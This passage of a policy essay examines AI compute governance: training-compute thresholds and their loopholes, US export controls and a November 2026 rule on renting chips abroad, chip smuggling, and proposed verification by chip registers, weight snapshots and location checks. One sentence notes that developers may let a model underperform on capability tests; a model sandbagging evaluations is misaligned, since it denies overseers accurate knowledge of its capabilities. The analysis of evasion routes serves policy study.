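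Many methods of improving a model's performance with extra inference stop helping after a certain amount, although Ord notes that OpenAI demonstrated its o3 model using 10,000 times as much compute as its smallest reasoning model. Extra inference is also expensive, so a developer or user may be able to afford it only for a few important tasks. That expense offers little protection if one of those tasks is finding a way into a bank's computers.

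*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) found that neither the EU threshold nor the revoked US order attached any duty to inference. Adding inference to the count is hard because the total would depend on how someone uses the model, so the same model could be below the threshold for one customer and above it for another. Ord suggests a second, lower threshold, perhaps 10²⁴, for models trained to make good use of heavy inference. He concedes that this would be more complicated and less clear-cut.

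Reinforcement learning is easier to count, though the factor of 6 covers only learning from tokens, not generating them. Suppose the example model generates 10 trillion tokens while attempting tasks, and its developer trains it on all of them. Generating them takes about two operations per parameter per token, or 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and learning from them takes six, or 2.4 × 10²⁵. The total rises from 9.6 × 10²⁵ to 1.28 × 10²⁶, which puts the model above California's threshold. It would still be below the threshold under a law that counted only pre-training. Ignoring refinement was easier to justify in 2024, when it usually added about 1%.

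In September 2025, Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 had probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, an earlier and generally less capable OpenAI model. OpenAI had apparently focused more on refining a smaller model. A threshold set between the two would have covered only the weaker model. Epoch AI expected later models to return to larger training runs, so this may have been temporary, but it shows that even within one company, a model trained with more compute can be less capable.

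Distillation, training one model (the "student") on the outputs of another (the "teacher"), causes a similar problem. Suppose the example model writes 10 trillion tokens and a student with 20 billion active parameters trains on them. Training the student takes 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The EU also counts the compute for generating synthetic training data, which adds 8 × 10²⁴, but the total of 9.2 × 10²⁴ is still below 10²⁵. The student will probably be worse than its teacher overall, but it may come close on the tasks that the outputs cover. The New York legislature anticipated this when it passed a version of the RAISE Act in June 2025 that covered models distilled from a frontier model if the compute cost more than $5 million.

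Developers can also stay below a threshold by building on a finished model, which *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists alongside distillation. Under the European Commission's guidance, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For the example model, that is 3.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than three times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. If the company doesn't know the original figure, the cutoff is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP instead (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*), so a company modifying the example model would face a stricter test if it didn't know how much compute the original used.

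### The case for a crude filter

Heim and Koessler accept much of this. They argue that training compute correlates with how well a model predicts data, prediction with capability, and capability with risk. These correlations are imperfect, so they call compute "a very crude proxy for risk". They defend it as a first filter because regulators can measure it cheaply, know it before training and check it without seeing a company's secrets. In their view, regulators should use compute to decide which models a developer must report and test, then use the test results to decide which safeguards to require. Environmental regulators in the United States work in a similar way, first checking whether a pollutant exceeds a set concentration and doing a full risk assessment only if it does.

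On this view, a compute threshold can be crude if the duty it triggers is light. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) gives the example of registration. If a harmless model crosses the threshold, its developer does some unnecessary paperwork, and the government learns more about who is building what. The same error would be much more serious if crossing the threshold meant a ban on release.

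Hooker doubts that a compute threshold catches the right models. Researchers have a poor record of predicting which abilities appear at which scale, so nobody can say that danger begins at 10²⁵ or 10²⁶. A threshold treats two models trained with the same compute as equally risky, even if only one has had safety training. The revoked US order set a lower threshold of 10²³ for biological models, and at least one model used six times that much compute without seeming clearly more dangerous than its predecessors. A developer could also avoid the lower threshold by keeping biological sequences below half of the training data.

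Light duties work well for harmless models above the compute threshold. They do little about dangerous models below it, because those models never reach the tests meant to correct the threshold's mistakes. The EU's power to designate such models helps, but only if officials learn about a model in time. As smaller models improve, the EU will have to rely on this power more, and the case for a fixed definition like California's will weaken.

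### Revenue, the developer or tested capability

California and New York already combine a compute threshold with a revenue threshold. Both states impose most duties only on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, an amount that Anthropic took in every three days in its third quarter. Revenue is easy to audit, and the threshold spares small companies that could not afford to comply. But a developer may do dangerous work well before it earns that much. Safe Superintelligence, which OpenAI's former chief scientist co-founded in 2024, raised billions of dollars before it had a product to sell.

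A law could instead apply to the developer as a whole, based on its total spending on AI research or the total compute it uses in a year. That would cover inference, reinforcement learning, distillation and models that the company uses only internally, and the developer could not avoid regulation by splitting its work into several smaller runs. It would also avoid arguments over what counts as a single model. But it could burden a large company whose models are unremarkable, and it would miss a small team that modifies an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters are public) in a dangerous way.

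Tested capability is the measure closest to what governments care about, but it is a poor first trigger for regulation. Testers may miss a dangerous ability because they prompted the model in the wrong way, and developers have a motive to choose easy tests or let a model underperform. Results also arrive only after the model is at least partly trained, when it could already be stolen. Heim and Koessler also considered "effective compute", which adjusts training compute for better algorithms, but the adjustment depends on the choice of performance test, and they advised regulators against using it for now. Counting users is simpler, and the EU can consider a model's reach when deciding whether to designate it, but users can be counted only after release.

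The triggers work better in sequence because they become available at different times. A developer's size and spending are known before it plans a particular model, training compute is known before the run, and test results come during and after the run. A law could therefore require large developers to report all their major projects, use a compute threshold to decide which models need thorough testing before release, and make the most expensive safeguards depend on the results. The compute threshold would still apply to developers too small for the reporting requirement, and regulators would need a power like the EU's to designate a model that falls below the threshold.

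## Controlling who can obtain advanced AI chips

A compute threshold applies only to developers within the lawmaker's jurisdiction. To influence developers elsewhere, chiefly in China, the United States uses export controls, which require a seller to get a government licence before supplying those developers with advanced chips or chipmaking machines. The controls limit how much compute a buyer can get but don't regulate how carefully it trains its models.

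### From lithography to the cloud

Nvidia and AMD design most advanced AI chips, but neither owns a chip factory. A foundry, in most cases TSMC, makes the chips with ASML's lithography machines, which print circuit patterns with light. Packaging firms then join the processors to stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which supplies data fast enough to keep them running. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all of this memory. Server makers such as Super Micro build the packaged chips into machines, which data-centre operators buy to use or rent out.

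The effect of a refusal to sell depends on the step in the supply chain. If ASML refuses, a country struggles to produce its own advanced chips, but it keeps the machines it already has, and the shortage may take years to show. If Nvidia refuses, the buyer is affected much sooner, but resellers and server makers also handle the chips, and any of them might sell. A cloud operator can cut off a customer in minutes and keep the chips. Lithography, fabrication and memory are the easiest steps to police because few companies are involved, while many more supply servers and cloud services.

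ASML, TSMC, SK Hynix and Samsung are all foreign, so the United States regulates their sales through its foreign direct product rule. The rule covers items made entirely abroad if they are based on American technology or made with American-designed equipment, as Mondaq's *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory* explains. In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, extended the rule to foreign chipmaking machines that contain even one American chip, and told exporters to presume that all chipmaking machines do. For most types of machine, the extension blocks sales only to factories on a US blacklist. The same package of rules also restricted high-bandwidth memory.

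### From a ban to licensed sales

BIS announced the first broad controls on 7 October 2022. Mondaq's *BIS Imposes New Controls Targeting China's Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Industries* (2022) reports that BIS wanted to limit China's ability to build advanced weapons, speed up military decisions and commit human rights abuses. The article warned that the controls would last only if allies such as Japan, South Korea and Taiwan adopted similar ones.

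Chip designers then sold China products that fell just below the limits. In October 2023 BIS replaced its limit on how fast chips exchange data with one on performance density, the computing performance per unit of chip area, and extended licensing to 43 countries through which chips might reach China (Mondaq, *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*). Nvidia designed another chip, the H20, to fit the new limits. The H100, Nvidia's standard chip at the time, is 3.3 to 6.7 times as fast as the H20 in the number formats that AI uses, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. legislators criticize decision to resume Nvidia H20 GPU shipments to China*.

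In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which required licences worldwide. It sorted countries into three tiers and capped each country in the middle tier at roughly 50,000 high-end chips. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, but took 18 months to replace it.

The US government's policy on direct chip sales to China went from refusal to approval within a year. The government blocked Nvidia's H20 in April 2025 and lifted the block in July. In December it allowed sales of the H200, then Nvidia's second-most advanced chip, in return for a 25% fee, as Free Malaysia Today's *Trump’s green light for Nvidia chip sales to China* (2025) reported. A rule in the Federal Register (2026) set the conditions the following month. A company's shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed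 half its shipments of that product to American customers, and the Chinese buyer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely.

The Commerce Department approved 879,000 H200s and comparable AMD chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, about a quarter of the 3.4 million that companies had asked to ship. Few seem to have arrived. By May about ten Chinese companies had permission to buy H200s but none had received any, and in July an official told Congress that shipments had begun but were very few. Nvidia has since stopped shipping H200s to China, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*.

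### The rule of 16 November 2026

Chinese companies that could not buy advanced chips could still rent them in Malaysia or Singapore. The 2023 rule barred exports to third countries "for an entity" based in China but did not mention rental, as National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) recounts. BIS had advised that renting out computing power was not an export, because the provider ships nothing to the user.

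On 16 November 2026 BIS announced a rule to close this gap, and it took effect three days later. The rule has two main licence requirements, both covering servers as well as chips.

| | Data centres serving restricted companies | Shipments to five countries |
|---|---|---|
| Where it applies | Any country outside the United States | Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil |
| What triggers it | Providing restricted companies with more than 12 million aggregate TPP | Any advanced chip the rule covers, whatever its use |
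| US-owned data centres | Not exempt | Exempt if the supplier reports monthly |
| Main other exemption | Compute used only for commercial recommendation systems | A few existing licence exceptions |

A company is restricted if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, Russia or Iran. A Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese company therefore counts as Chinese. The exemption for recommendation systems covers tools that rank or suggest products and content, such as those used by online shops and social networks, but not systems that generate new content.

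Total processing performance (TPP) is a chip's operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it handles. An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives about 15,800 TPP. Aggregate TPP is the sum over all the chips, so 12 million TPP equals about 760 H100s. The Vanguard USA (2026) gives TechCrunch's rounder figure of 750 and notes that it also applies to the H200.

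If they did useful work 40% of the time, 760 H100s would supply about 9.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP in a year, just under the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP run in the earlier example would take them more than seven years. So the limit rules out frontier training without a licence but allows research and smaller models. It is also stricter than the rule it replaced, which let companies export more than twice as much in a low-volume order without a licence, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

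Data centres that pool their work count together, so an operator cannot avoid the limit by splitting a cluster between connected buildings. The rule also covers indirect customers. If a European company rents the chips and trains a model for a Chinese one, the compute counts as provided to the Chinese company. Suppliers must obtain information about how the data centre checks its customers, and if the data centre will not or cannot provide enough, BIS presumes that the supplier knew of the forbidden use. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) adds that chips already installed abroad can come under the rule when their use changes.

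Data centres that already serve restricted companies have 90 days from the effective date, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence to continue. Some operators may not know whether they need one. WilmerHale points out that the duty falls on operators providing "significant" computing power, which the rule does not define, although BIS seems to mean the 12 million limit. BIS also claims that the 2023 rule already covered some rentals, such as those in which a Chinese company used more than half of a data centre's compute. It wants companies that broke the rule under this interpretation to report themselves, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

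The legal basis for regulating rentals is uncertain. BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, which would have given it explicit power over rentals. The House passed the bill, but it has not become law. An operator challenging the rule in court could cite both the bill and the agency's earlier advice that rental was not an export.

BIS also tightened controls further up the supply chain. Foundries and packaging firms now need a licence to transfer certain advanced chips to any destination, unless BIS has approved their designer or the designer qualifies as authorised. Holland & Knight note that designers headquartered in Israel cannot qualify as authorised, so those without existing approval face immediate disruption. A separate provision requires licences for the United Arab Emirates, except for transactions involving only entities that the US has already approved.

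The rule formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule, including its country tiers. BIS has instead threatened import restrictions and new licence requirements for countries that tolerate evasion.

### Rented chips and smuggled chips

The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, estimated in October 2026 that rented capacity abroad would make up 24% of China's compute by the end of the year and 31% by the end of 2027. About three quarters of the rented capacity was in Southeast Asia, according to UA.News' *US tightens oversight of remote access to AI chips*. If the estimate is right, a complete end to rental would deprive Chinese companies of about a quarter of their compute. The actual loss will probably be smaller, because they can still rent below the limit, use the exemption for recommendation systems or find a data centre that obtains a licence.

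The earlier controls probably caused much of this rental, since Chinese companies turned to foreign data centres after losing the right to import the chips. But the controls did not cause the whole data-centre boom in Southeast Asia. Malaysia also has fairly cheap electricity and good undersea cables, and its second finance minister says that the companies running the largest data centres there are mostly Western. The new rule has already made investors more cautious in Johor, Malaysia's main data-centre hub, according to The Straits Times' *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (2026). CIMB, a Malaysian bank, calculated that in its worst case, where data centres are disrupted for six months, the rule could take 0.19 percentage points off the country's economic growth in 2027.

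Smuggled chips are harder to count. In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three people associated with Super Micro. Mint's *Nvidia chip row* puts the value of the servers involved at $2.5 billion. That figure is an allegation about one network, and nobody can estimate a national total from it without knowing what share of smuggling investigators find.

The best-known investigation concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that began as part of a Chinese gaming business. Between 2023 and November 2025, it and its affiliates imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware, according to Bloomberg reporting relayed by HeadTopics' *Megaspeed Blacklisted by US for Nvidia Chip Diversion Suspicions*. Some of those chips are in Southeast Asian data centres, where Chinese customers rent them, but US officials suspect that Megaspeed sent others on to China. The company denies wrongdoing.

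BIS opened its investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for records in May 2025. The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reported that Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed a month later. The government did not add Megaspeed to its Entity List, a trade blacklist, until 23 November 2026.

Even the effect of the listing is disputed. Chris McGuire, a former US export-control official, argued that it would barely affect Megaspeed's access to Nvidia chips, because BIS had left out a designation that extends a listing to goods made abroad, and TSMC makes most of the chips in Taiwan. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* answered that another rule already covers advanced AI chips wherever they are made. On that reading, the listing matters because BIS presumes it will refuse a listed company's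 license applications but considers other companies' applications case by case.

### Chinese chips and Chinese models

Figures for Chinese chip production are old and rough. In July 2025 John Moolenaar, a Republican who chairs the House committee on China, compared an expected 200,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910B chips that year with more than 14 million AI processors American companies planned to deploy. Moolenaar was arguing for tighter controls, and the Huawei number was based on the assumption that production had not grown since 2024. China has continued to invest since then. DeepSeek plans to train its next-generation V5 model mainly on Huawei's newer Ascend 950 chips in 2027, although other large Chinese companies still depend heavily on Nvidia's software, according to Business Standard.

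Huang says that US controls fuelled Huawei's rise. They must have helped somewhat, because a Chinese company that cannot buy from Nvidia has more reason to buy from Huawei. But the Chinese government wanted a domestic chip industry anyway. Stewart Baker, a former National Security Agency official, expects it to push as hard as possible for one even if the United States sells it H200s. Restrictions on chipmaking machines, meanwhile, hinder Huawei by making its chips harder to produce in volume. The growth of Chinese chipmakers since 2022 therefore cannot show whether the controls as a whole helped or hurt them.

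The gap between Chinese and American models is hard to interpret for similar reasons. Epoch AI estimated at the start of 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average since 2023, which fits Amodei's range of six to twelve months. That average covers only years when controls were already in force, so it provides no earlier gap for comparison. American developers have also spent more and had a head start with large language models, while Chinese developers may have narrowed the gap by distilling American models.

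Moonshot, a Chinese company, released Kimi K3 in July 2026, and observers saw it as a major step towards closing the gap between open-weight models and the best closed ones. This could mean that Chinese developers need fewer advanced chips than US officials thought, or that they have more of them. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, claimed in November that DeepSeek, Moonshot and two other Chinese developers had built their latest models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the US does not allow Nvidia to sell to China. If he is right, a small gap is evidence of weak enforcement and tells us little about what a well-enforced ban would do.

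### Lobbying, fees and trade talks

Export controls cost Nvidia sales, and it has fought them openly. Semafor's *US announces new controls on artificial intelligence* (2025) reported that Nvidia called the AI Diffusion Rule "unprecedented and misguided" on the day it came out. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met President Trump the week before the government allowed H20 sales in July 2025. He met Trump and several Republican senators again on 3 December, and Bloomberg reported the same day that Congress would drop limits on chip exports from its annual defence bill. Trump approved H200 exports five days later.

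Lobbying may not have decided the matter, because the administration had its own argument for selling chips to China. David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, wanted to keep Chinese companies using American chips so that Huawei would not dominate the world market. Six senators from both parties disagreed and introduced a bill that would require the government to refuse licences for more powerful chips for at least 30 months, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Congress moves to limit advanced chip exports to China* (2025).

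The 25% fee gives the government a financial interest in approving sales. If each chip sold for $30,000, for example, the fee on 879,000 chips would bring in about $6.6 billion. A fee can also make the control look like a tax, which weakens the case for asking an ally such as the Netherlands to give up its own sales for security reasons.

American negotiators have also traded chip controls for concessions from China. When the government allowed H20 sales, the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the restrictions had been "a negotiating chip" in talks with China, although officials had previously insisted that they were not negotiable. Hawkins (2025), in *Nvidia, AMD to restart AI chip sales to China*, reported that China allowed more exports of rare-earth minerals in return. The November 2026 rule came out on the day Trump left for Asia, three days before he met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen.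 China threatened countermeasures that week, and its suspension of a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was due to expire later that month.

Bargaining over chip controls may be worthwhile for trade, but it makes the controls less effective at slowing anyone down. A Chinese developer that expects the next summit to reopen sales can wait for better chips. A Chinese investor who has seen several policy reversals also has good reason to fund domestic chips.

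Officials also disagree among themselves. BIS described the November rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations said in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) that he had never seen BIS issue a rule it had not written. Mediafax's *Scandalul Nvidia se extinde la Alibaba și Megaspeed* (2026) relayed a report that Bessent and the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, were divided over the restrictions. Lutnick's department must still process the licences and investigate breaches. If the department is unenthusiastic, it can weaken the rule by approving most applications or checking few of them.

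### Does denying chips make AI development safer?

Supporters of the controls mostly argue that AI is safer in American hands than in an adversary's. BIS justified the November rule by citing the danger that other states would use advanced computing to develop weapons of mass destruction, attack critical infrastructure or upset the military balance, according to Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). Less compute should make each of these harder or slower. Delay could also help against misuse by others, because Chinese developers publish many of their best models, and defenders would have more time to prepare before a dangerous capability reached the public.

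A longer lead could also allow American developers to be more careful, but keeping chips from China does not widen their leads over each other. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, the leader takes more precautions as its lead over its closest rival grows. For Anthropic or OpenAI, that rival is another American company, only a few months away. Keeping chips from China may even speed up the race among American companies, because foundry capacity is limited and chips that Nvidia cannot sell in China can go to its American customers. The rule on H200 sales protects this supply by requiring that exports not divert foundry capacity from American users.

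Chip controls could lead China's developers to take either more risks or fewer. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe found that a very hostile laggard takes the greatest risks when it is fairly close behind, and fewer when it is far behind. Controls that slow China by a few months might therefore encourage recklessness, while much stricter ones might prevent it. Controls with frequent exceptions seem more likely to produce a small gap.

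Export controls can also weaken later diplomacy. While Chinese developers depend on American chips, the United States can offer access in return for limits on how the chips are used. It loses that option if China learns to make enough of its own. Sacks argues for selling H200s partly to preserve this dependence, but Baker called the idea "a delusion", arguing that China will seek independence whatever the United States sells.

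The case that export controls reduce misuse by hostile states is stronger than the case that they make developers more careful. Both assume that compute matters and that enforcement works reasonably well, but the second also assumes that American developers will spend the extra time on safety, which export licences don't require.

### Controlling a model instead of a chip

The AI Diffusion Rule also required licences to export the weights of closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ FLOP. It exempted open-weight models, since a licence could do little to restrict files that anyone can download. The government never enforced this control, and BIS removed it in November 2026 along with the rest of the rule.

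In June 2026 the United States restricted access to Anthropic's models rather than to the chips behind them. Customers of a closed model send questions to the developer's servers and get answers, but never receive the weights. The developer can therefore cut off a user at any time, whereas Nvidia cannot take back a chip it has sold. The government also has only one company to instruct, and that company can see who its customers claim to be.

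That advantage disappears if someone steals the weights, and even without a theft, a customer can pass answers to someone the developer has refused. Restricting access also does not stop a foreign developer from training an equally capable model, so it cannot fully replace control over chips.

US policymakers have also discussed restricting Chinese open-weight models within the United States, where many small and medium-sized businesses use them because they are cheap. Removing the files from the internet would be difficult. Congress could ban downloading or deploying the models. A ban might deter an American company with lawyers and auditors, but it would do much less to stop a criminal who already has a copy.

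## Checking what large data centres are used for

Compute thresholds and export controls depend on facts that a data centre's operator knows and a regulator usually doesn't, such as how long a training run lasted and who was renting the chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) divides the inspector's job into four questions: whether the developer described its computing accurately, whether that computing followed the rules, whether the known data centres did anything else, and whether there are data centres that nobody declared. A cheat will exploit whichever question inspectors are worst at answering, so the overall chance of detection is roughly the chance of detection on that question. In practice, inspectors have to start by looking for undeclared sites, because they can't inspect a building they don't know about.

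### Finding the sites and counting the chips

Electricity use makes a large cluster hard to hide. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, and roughly twice that with its share of servers, networking and cooling. A cluster of 20,000 needs about 28 megawatts, enough for more than 20,000 American homes. Inspectors can look for such loads in power companies' records, and for substations, generators and cooling equipment in satellite images. But a factory can use just as much power, and an operator can generate its own. The 760 H100s that the November 2026 rule allows without a licence need only about one megawatt, which would hardly stand out. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images as a supplement to stronger checks.

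Inspectors can also compare the chips they find with sales records. If sellers delivered 1,000,000 chips to a country and inspectors can find only 960,000, the missing 40,000 are enough for two clusters of 20,000. Sales records go out of date when owners resell chips, so *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes an international register that starts at the factory. In 2023 fewer than two dozen factories could make chips with features of 14 nanometres or smaller, the kind that efficient training requires. Inspectors would count the chips there, and every company that handled them would have to account for them until they reached their final owner. The last known holder would be responsible for any that went missing. Owners would later report each resale and each broken chip.

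A new register would miss chips already sold. Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that Nvidia alone shipped nearly 4 million data-centre chips in 2023. Governments could order owners to declare the chips they already have, but those hiding something might not comply. The problem should shrink as newer chips outperform the old ones. Until then, Shavit concedes, inspectors cannot reliably detect training runs below a certain size, which depends on the stock of unmonitored chips.

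### Who is renting the chips

When an owner rents out its chips, the register lists the cloud provider, not the developer. The provider then has to check its customers much as a bank does, finding out who they are, who ultimately owns them, whether they are renting for someone else and how much compute they use in total. These checks matter most in Southeast Asia, where Chinese developers probably rent most of their foreign compute. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, called the practice "unacceptable" at a hearing on 3 December 2026, according to Hendrix's *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (2026).

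A cloud provider can see how many chips a customer rents and for how long, but it may see little of the customer's work. Confidential Computing, a security feature of recent AI chips, encrypts a customer's data so that even the provider cannot read it. This protects honest customers' secrets but also makes it harder for the provider to notice forbidden work.

Customers can also split their orders. A Chinese developer could rent 700 H100s from each of ten providers, keeping each rental below the November limit. The limit covers data centres that pool their work, but a provider may not know that its 700 chips are being pooled with others. Only an authority that received reports from all ten providers would notice. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring providers to report violations, so that a provider that failed to report one it should have detected would also come under suspicion.

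### Weight snapshots and training records

Once inspectors know where the chips are and who uses them, they still have to find out what the chips computed. Shavit's scheme relies on a large model not fitting on one chip. During training, each chip therefore holds part of the model's weights, which change with every step.

At random moments, software built into the chip pauses the chip and copies its portion of the weights to the developer's own storage. The chip also computes a hash, a short fingerprint that would be different if anyone altered the copy, and stores the hash where the developer cannot change it. The timing has to be random because a developer that knew when the next snapshot was due could swap in harmless weights just beforehand.

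An inspector later takes some of the chips, reads the hashes and asks the developer for the matching weights. For each set of weights, the developer must also supply a training record containing the data in the order the model received it, the settings, and full copies of the model saved during training. If the record is genuine, repeating the training from one saved copy should produce the next. The match will only be approximate, because small hardware variations make identical runs diverge.

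Repeating the whole run would take as much compute as the original, so the inspector repeats only some segments. With 1,000 segments, rerunning ten takes about 1% of the original compute. But someone cheating could hide a false step in just one segment, and ten segments chosen at random would include it only 1% of the time. Researchers have proposed better ways to choose segments, and others have shown how to evade these methods.

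Shavit's version of the problem is harder still, because a cheating developer has the true training record and may be willing to spend more on forging a false one than it spent on training. One defence is to make the developer commit to its data and settings before the run, when it can't yet know what weights a snapshot will capture. This doesn't work well for reinforcement learning, where the model generates much of its own training data during the run. Developers rely on reinforcement learning far more than they did in 2023, so this weakness has become more serious.

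The training record contains nearly everything a developer wants to keep secret. Shavit proposes using a small "trusted cluster", disconnected from the internet, that both sides have checked. The developer first hands over only hashes of its records. It later loads the records into the trusted cluster, which reruns the segments, tests the model against the rules and reports only whether it passed. Confidential Computing could do a similar job inside the developer's own chips. The UK's AI Security Institute has used it in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit, to run confidential safety tests. The pilot is encouraging, but Anthropic was cooperating, and an inspector also has to deal with developers who don't cooperate.

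### How many chips to inspect

Inspectors can examine a random sample of chips, since one incriminating snapshot is enough to expose a violation. Suppose a country has 1,000,000 registered chips and uses 20,000 of them, or 2%, for a forbidden run. If inspectors examine 150 chips, the chance that they miss all those used for the run is 0.98¹⁵⁰, or about 5%, so they have about a 95% chance of examining at least one. If the 20,000 chips are instead at a site missing from the register, inspectors who sample only registered chips have no chance of finding them, however many they examine.

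The 150 inspections are enough only if every chip used in the forbidden part of the run holds a snapshot from it. Shavit assumed that each chip takes a snapshot every ten days on average. If the forbidden part lasted 30 days, about 5% of those chips would have no snapshot from it, and the inspectors would need 157 inspections. If it lasted ten days, 37% would have none, and they would need 236.

Using fewer chips for longer hardly helps the developer avoid detection. A run on 2,000 chips takes ten times as long, but if inspectors check 150 chips a month for ten months, they again have a 95% chance of finding one used in the run, though they may find it much later.

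The number of inspections depends heavily on the size of run a rule forbids. The table uses Shavit's figures for a world with 10 million chips as fast as the H100, where inspectors want a 90% chance of catching a run within 30 days of its end. The last column applies his assumption that one inspector can check 1,000 chips a year.

| Size of run (FLOP) | Chips to inspect each year | Inspectors |
|---|---|---|
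| 3.1 × 10²³ | 2,430,000 | 2,430 |
| 9.9 × 10²⁴ | 77,200 | 78 |
| 1.27 × 10²⁶ | 6,020 | 7 |
| 1.3 × 10²⁸ | 58 | 1 |

A rule at the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ would therefore need about 78 inspectors, and one at California's threshold of 10²⁶ would need fewer than ten. Faster chips raise these numbers, because a developer needs fewer chips for the same run. With chips three times as fast, Shavit estimated 232 inspectors for a run of about 10²⁵, slightly fewer than the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency had for the world's nuclear sites in 2021. These figures leave out the cost of rerunning training segments and storing the records. Shavit expects that cost to grow in line with the compute developers use.

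An inspector would also confirm each chip's serial number and look for tampering. Shavit accepts that an owner with unlimited physical access can defeat a chip's security, but most such attacks do damage that is very hard to hide. So tampering with all 20,000 chips would leave 20,000 damaged chips for inspectors to find.

### Checks built into the chips

Snapshots are one of several functions that designers could build into chips, and these differ widely in how ready they are.

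| Mechanism | Purpose | Readiness in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Location check | Show that a chip is where its owner says | Nvidia's software covers more than 100,000 chips |
| Weight snapshots | Record what a chip was training | A design with unsolved problems |
| Expiring licence | Slow or stop a chip unless someone renews its permission | A proposal, which Nvidia opposes in the form of a kill switch |
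| Limits on linking chips | Stop owners from combining many chips for one large run | Chipmakers can slow the links, but inspectors lack a proven way to check how owners connected them |

A trusted server can check a chip's location by sending it a message and timing the reply, which the chip signs with a secret key. No signal travels faster than light, so if the server is in Kuala Lumpur and the chip is in Shenzhen, about 2,500 kilometres away, the round trip takes at least 17 milliseconds, and about 25 through optical fibre. The owner can delay a reply but cannot speed it up, so a reply within five milliseconds shows that the key is not in China. But if the owner has extracted the key, the chip may be in China while another device in Malaysia uses the key to sign replies.

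Large training runs need fast connections between chips, so limiting those connections could constrain such runs. Nvidia made the H800, a chip with slower links, for China under the 2022 export rules, but DeepSeek said that it still trained its V3 model on about 2,000 of them. A stricter design would let chips communicate quickly only within a small fixed group. Shavit considered such restrictions as a way to exempt small research clusters from monitoring, but left open how inspectors would confirm a cluster's layout afterwards.

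An expiring licence is the most powerful mechanism in the table and the easiest to abuse. A smuggled chip would slow down or stop once its licence ran out, even if nobody knew where it was. But whoever issued the licences could also disable an honest company's data centre, or another country's. Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips* (2025) quotes Nvidia as saying that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", because hackers could use them. Nvidia has a commercial motive, since foreign buyers who fear a remote shut-off may prefer Huawei, but its security argument is sound.

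Baker and colleagues found that researchers on small budgets had repeatedly broken leading companies' hardware security, and that Intel had counted 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's security features in 2024. Owners often cannot repair a flaw in the hardware without replacing the chip.

Any shut-off could require approval from several parties, which would make it harder for one government to abuse. Baker and colleagues also describe a milder arrangement in which the owner renews its own licences through a few designated chips and the inspector monitors those chips. The inspector would learn which chips are in use but could not stop them. This seems better for an agreement between rivals, because neither has to let the other shut off its chips.

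### Location checks in law and in use

The Chip Security Act would require American companies to secure exported AI chips against diversion, but it was still a proposal in early December 2026. House members introduced it in May 2025, and the Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act* (2025). In July it looked likely to be included in the Senate's annual defence bill, according to the Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026). Lawmakers were still trying to attach it to a defence bill in the week of the December hearing, as The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* reported.

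The Chip Security Act may not lead to electronic tracking even if it passes. The committee's version does not force companies to install location-tracking technology or a remote shut-off, and the commerce secretary could waive parts of it, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). The Commerce Department could instead accept site inspections or companies' own statements. Rehman (2026), who disclaims any legal expertise, objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the bill calls for "periodic" rather than random inspections. An owner who knows the date can move chips before the inspectors arrive. An amendment text from the House Rules Committee (2026) gives the department a year to write its final rule and lets it decide whether companies must report failed checks.

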